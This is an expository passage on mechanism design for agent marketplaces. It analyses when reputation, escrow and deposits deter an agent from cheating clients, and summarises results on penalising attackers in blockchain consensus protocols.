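A better reputation pulls in both directions. It increases the future fees that the agent would give up by cheating, but it also increases the amount the agent can seize now. To find out which effect wins, Gatta and colleagues consider the case where reputation changes very slowly, so that an honest agent's business stays at its present level. Let β be the weight the agent gives to next period's income relative to this period's. An honest agent's fees are then worth *f*v/(1 − β) in total, and a grab brings in θv at once.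 The temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

θ > *f*/(1 − β)

With their figures of θ = 0.7 and *f* = 0.06, the right-hand side is 0.6 when β = 0.9, so a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. When β = 0.95, it is 1.2, so a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. Agents with frequent clients have a higher β because their next fee arrives sooner.

When β = 0.9, restarting is worth about −0.045 overall, because re-entry costs 0.05 and a new identity starts with business of 0.01.

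| Present business, v | Value of staying honest | Value of a grab and a restart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.095 |
| 0.446 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.585 |

This agent behaves well until its business passes about 0.45, then cheats. Clients who look only at ratings would trust it most just before it cheats them. They could protect themselves by limiting how much the agent controls at any time, which lowers θ. The escrow in ERC-8183 does this for advance payments, because the provider cannot touch the money until the evaluator accepts the work. Escrow does not protect a file or a bank password that the client has to hand over first.

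The market can also require a deposit, equal to a share *k* of the agent's business, that the agent loses if it cheats. The immediate gain from cheating is then (θ − *k*)v. An honest agent gets its deposit back but can't use the money in the meantime. If the money could have earned a return of *a* per period elsewhere, the agent's profit on each unit of business falls from *f* to *f* − *ak*.

With β = 0.9 and *a* = 0.03, a deposit of about 8% of the agent's business is enough to keep it honest at every level of reputation, and lowers the value of honest work by about 4%. Raising the deposit to 30% would lower that value by 15% without making the agent any more honest. But the 8% figure applies only if the agent cares about its future. An agent that plans to close down after its present job has no later fees to lose and won't have to pay for re-entry, so deterring it would take a deposit of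 about 66%. Clients in an open system often can't tell which kind of agent they have hired.

Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never raises the quality of work among agents that stay honest, and may lower it. The deposit makes each unit of business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to spend money on earning good ratings. They also find that if *a* is greater than 1 − β, a larger deposit can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. In the slow-changing case, this effect never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as honest work remains profitable. They leave open what happens when deposits cost more than the fees they protect. A market can reduce the problem by paying interest on deposits.

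Gatta and colleagues then solved the full model by computer, without assuming that reputation changes slowly. They calculated the share of all combinations of F and M at which cheating was the better choice. Larger deposits and higher values of β generally reduced this share. The formula that assumes slow change closely matched the full solution when each period's ratings made up 0.1% of the agent's reputation, but became less accurate as that figure rose to 1%, 10% and 20%.

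They also compared agents that had to restart after cheating with agents that kept their old name. Cheating was generally attractive in more cases when the agent could keep its name, because a long record protects a cheat. If new ratings make up 1% of an agent's level, one fraud with the worst possible rating lowers an F of 0.95 only to about 0.94, and M may not fall at all. A market should therefore flag a proven fraud separately instead of averaging it with years of good reviews.

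The model leaves out two problems that matter a great deal in practice. It assumes that every grab is detected and loses the agent its deposit, and that nobody can fake a rating. If an agent could rebuild its reputation for a few cents, as seems possible judging by Xiong and colleagues' figures, it would restart with most of its old business, and the deposit would have to provide nearly all the deterrence.

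### Adding a deposit of 14

A deposit *D* that the market keeps after a violation raises the largest possible loss to

*V* − *V*₀ + *c* + *D*

In the running example, the agent's current name is worth 30, a new one is worth 25 and re-entry costs 1. An agent caught in a violation can still leave and return under a new name, but it forfeits its deposit of 14, so it loses 30 − 25 + 1 + 14 = 20 in total. That is just enough to deter a violation worth 10 with a 50% chance of detection.

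A deposit costs an honest newcomer much less than an entry fee of the same size. If the newcomer deposits 14 for a year and could have earned 5% on it elsewhere, it loses 0.70, whereas an entry fee would cost it the full 14. It still needs to have 14 to deposit, so deposits exclude newcomers without savings.

The deposit has to grow with the agent's business. Suppose a bidder with a deposit of 14 buys fish from ten auctioneers on the same morning and pays none of them. It gains 100 and loses at most 20. The market could require a deposit of 14 for each unpaid purchase, or stop the bidder from making a second purchase until it has paid for the first.

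*Who holds the deposit* matters because the holder may be dishonest too. A market operator that keeps forfeited deposits profits from every conviction, including false ones, so it would be better to pay the money to the victim or to a fund that the operator doesn't control. Paying victims gives agents a reason to invent violations, although the market can limit this by paying them no more than they lost. A program on a blockchain can hold the money without being able to spend it, but somebody still has to report violations to it.

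Deciding who proves the violation is harder. A program can check by itself that two signed messages contradict each other, but a person or an agent, such as the evaluator in ERC-8183, has to judge whether the fish delivered was rotten. An evaluator could reject good work to favour the client or accept bad work to favour the provider. Evaluators could also put up deposits, but then somebody would have to judge the evaluators.

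If Bidder 1 can withdraw its deposit as soon as it has the fish, the deposit deters nothing. The market has to hold the money for longer than it takes to notice a violation, report it and reach a verdict. If a buyer may need a day to discover that fish is rotten and an arbitrator needs three more to decide, the market should hold a seller's deposit for at least four days after its last sale. Few providers would accept such a long wait for a report whose errors come to light after six months.

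### When a shared ledger can make only the attackers pay

A blockchain has no operator to decide who has lost a deposit, so its members have to agree on this among themselves. They use a *consensus protocol*, a method for keeping everyone's copy of a ledger the same. The usual attack is to make honest members accept two conflicting ledgers as final. For example, Bidder 1's 40 has gone to the auctioneer in one ledger, but Bidder 1 has spent it elsewhere in the other. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) establishes when a protocol can punish such an attack without harming anyone else.

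A protocol is *expensive to attack in the absence of collapse* if, assuming market prices stay fixed, honest members can always recover what they invested and attackers lose part of their investment after any attack that produces conflicting ledgers. Because prices are assumed fixed, a crash in the currency, which would hurt every holder, does not count as punishment for the attackers.

Whether this is possible depends on which honest members are active, how long messages can take, and how large a share of the active members' resources the attackers may control. In most newer systems the resource is the deposit, called *stake*, and members vote in proportion to it.

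| Honest members with a stake | Message delays | Attackers may control | Can only the attackers pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is active at any time | Never exceed a known limit | Up to one half | No |
| All are active at all times | May exceed any limit for an unknown period | Up to one third | No |
| All are active at all times | Never exceed a known limit, which may be days or weeks | Up to any chosen share below two thirds | Yes, with a suitable protocol |

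The two negative results apply to protocols that continue to process transactions. The result in the second row assumes that the protocol must do so against any attackers with less than a one-third share, and that members can eventually cash out if nobody has noticed an attack. If the protocol only has to withstand attackers with a smaller share ρ, the impossibility begins at 1 − 2ρ instead of one third.

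The first result has a short proof. Divide the members into two groups, X and Y, with equal resources. The members of X dishonestly ignore Y and secretly build their own ledger, behaving as honest members would if Y had gone offline. Y hears nothing from X and also carries on, because the protocol has to work when members are absent. Later, X publishes its ledger. A newcomer then sees two groups that each claim the other was silent, and cannot tell which is lying. Any rule that took X's money would therefore also take it if Y had cheated and X was honest.

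If every honest member with a stake is sure to be active, the protocol can require votes from more than two thirds of the stake before a transaction becomes final. Any two groups of that size share more than a third of the stake. If two conflicting ledgers both become final, members with at least a third of the stake must therefore have voted for both, and their signatures prove it. The protocol can then take only those members' stake. Attackers with a share ρ\* of all stake, where ρ\* is above one third, keep at most (ρ\* − 1/3)/ρ\* of what they had, so attackers with half of all stake lose at least two thirds of theirs.

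Proof of guilt leads to punishment only if all honest members receive it before the attackers can cash out, and then agree on a new ledger without the forfeited stake. The case in the second row of the table fails because the proof can arrive too late. Dishonest members can send conflicting information to two honest groups while messages between the groups are delayed. The groups then accept conflicting ledgers without noticing, and the attackers sell their stake before the messages get through. If the delay has a known limit, the protocol can make withdrawals take longer than that limit. Budish and colleagues' protocol does this, and they think the same reasoning justifies Ethereum's long wait for withdrawing stake.

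The requirement that all honest stakeholders be active conflicts with the freedom to join and leave that defines an open system. A protocol can come closer to meeting this requirement by keeping a public list of depositors and fining those who stop participating, as Ethereum does, but this also fines honest members who lose their connection. Outsiders can still join freely, so the system remains open, but depositors who want to leave must give notice and wait.

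None of this applies directly to a fish market whose operator keeps the only ledger, since its members have already chosen to trust that operator. If the market moves its deposits to a blockchain, they are only as safe as the blockchain's consensus protocol. That protocol can detect a member who signs two conflicting ledgers. It can't detect an auctioneer who sells rotten fish, because the sale doesn't involve signing conflicting ledgers, so the buyer still needs an arbitrator.
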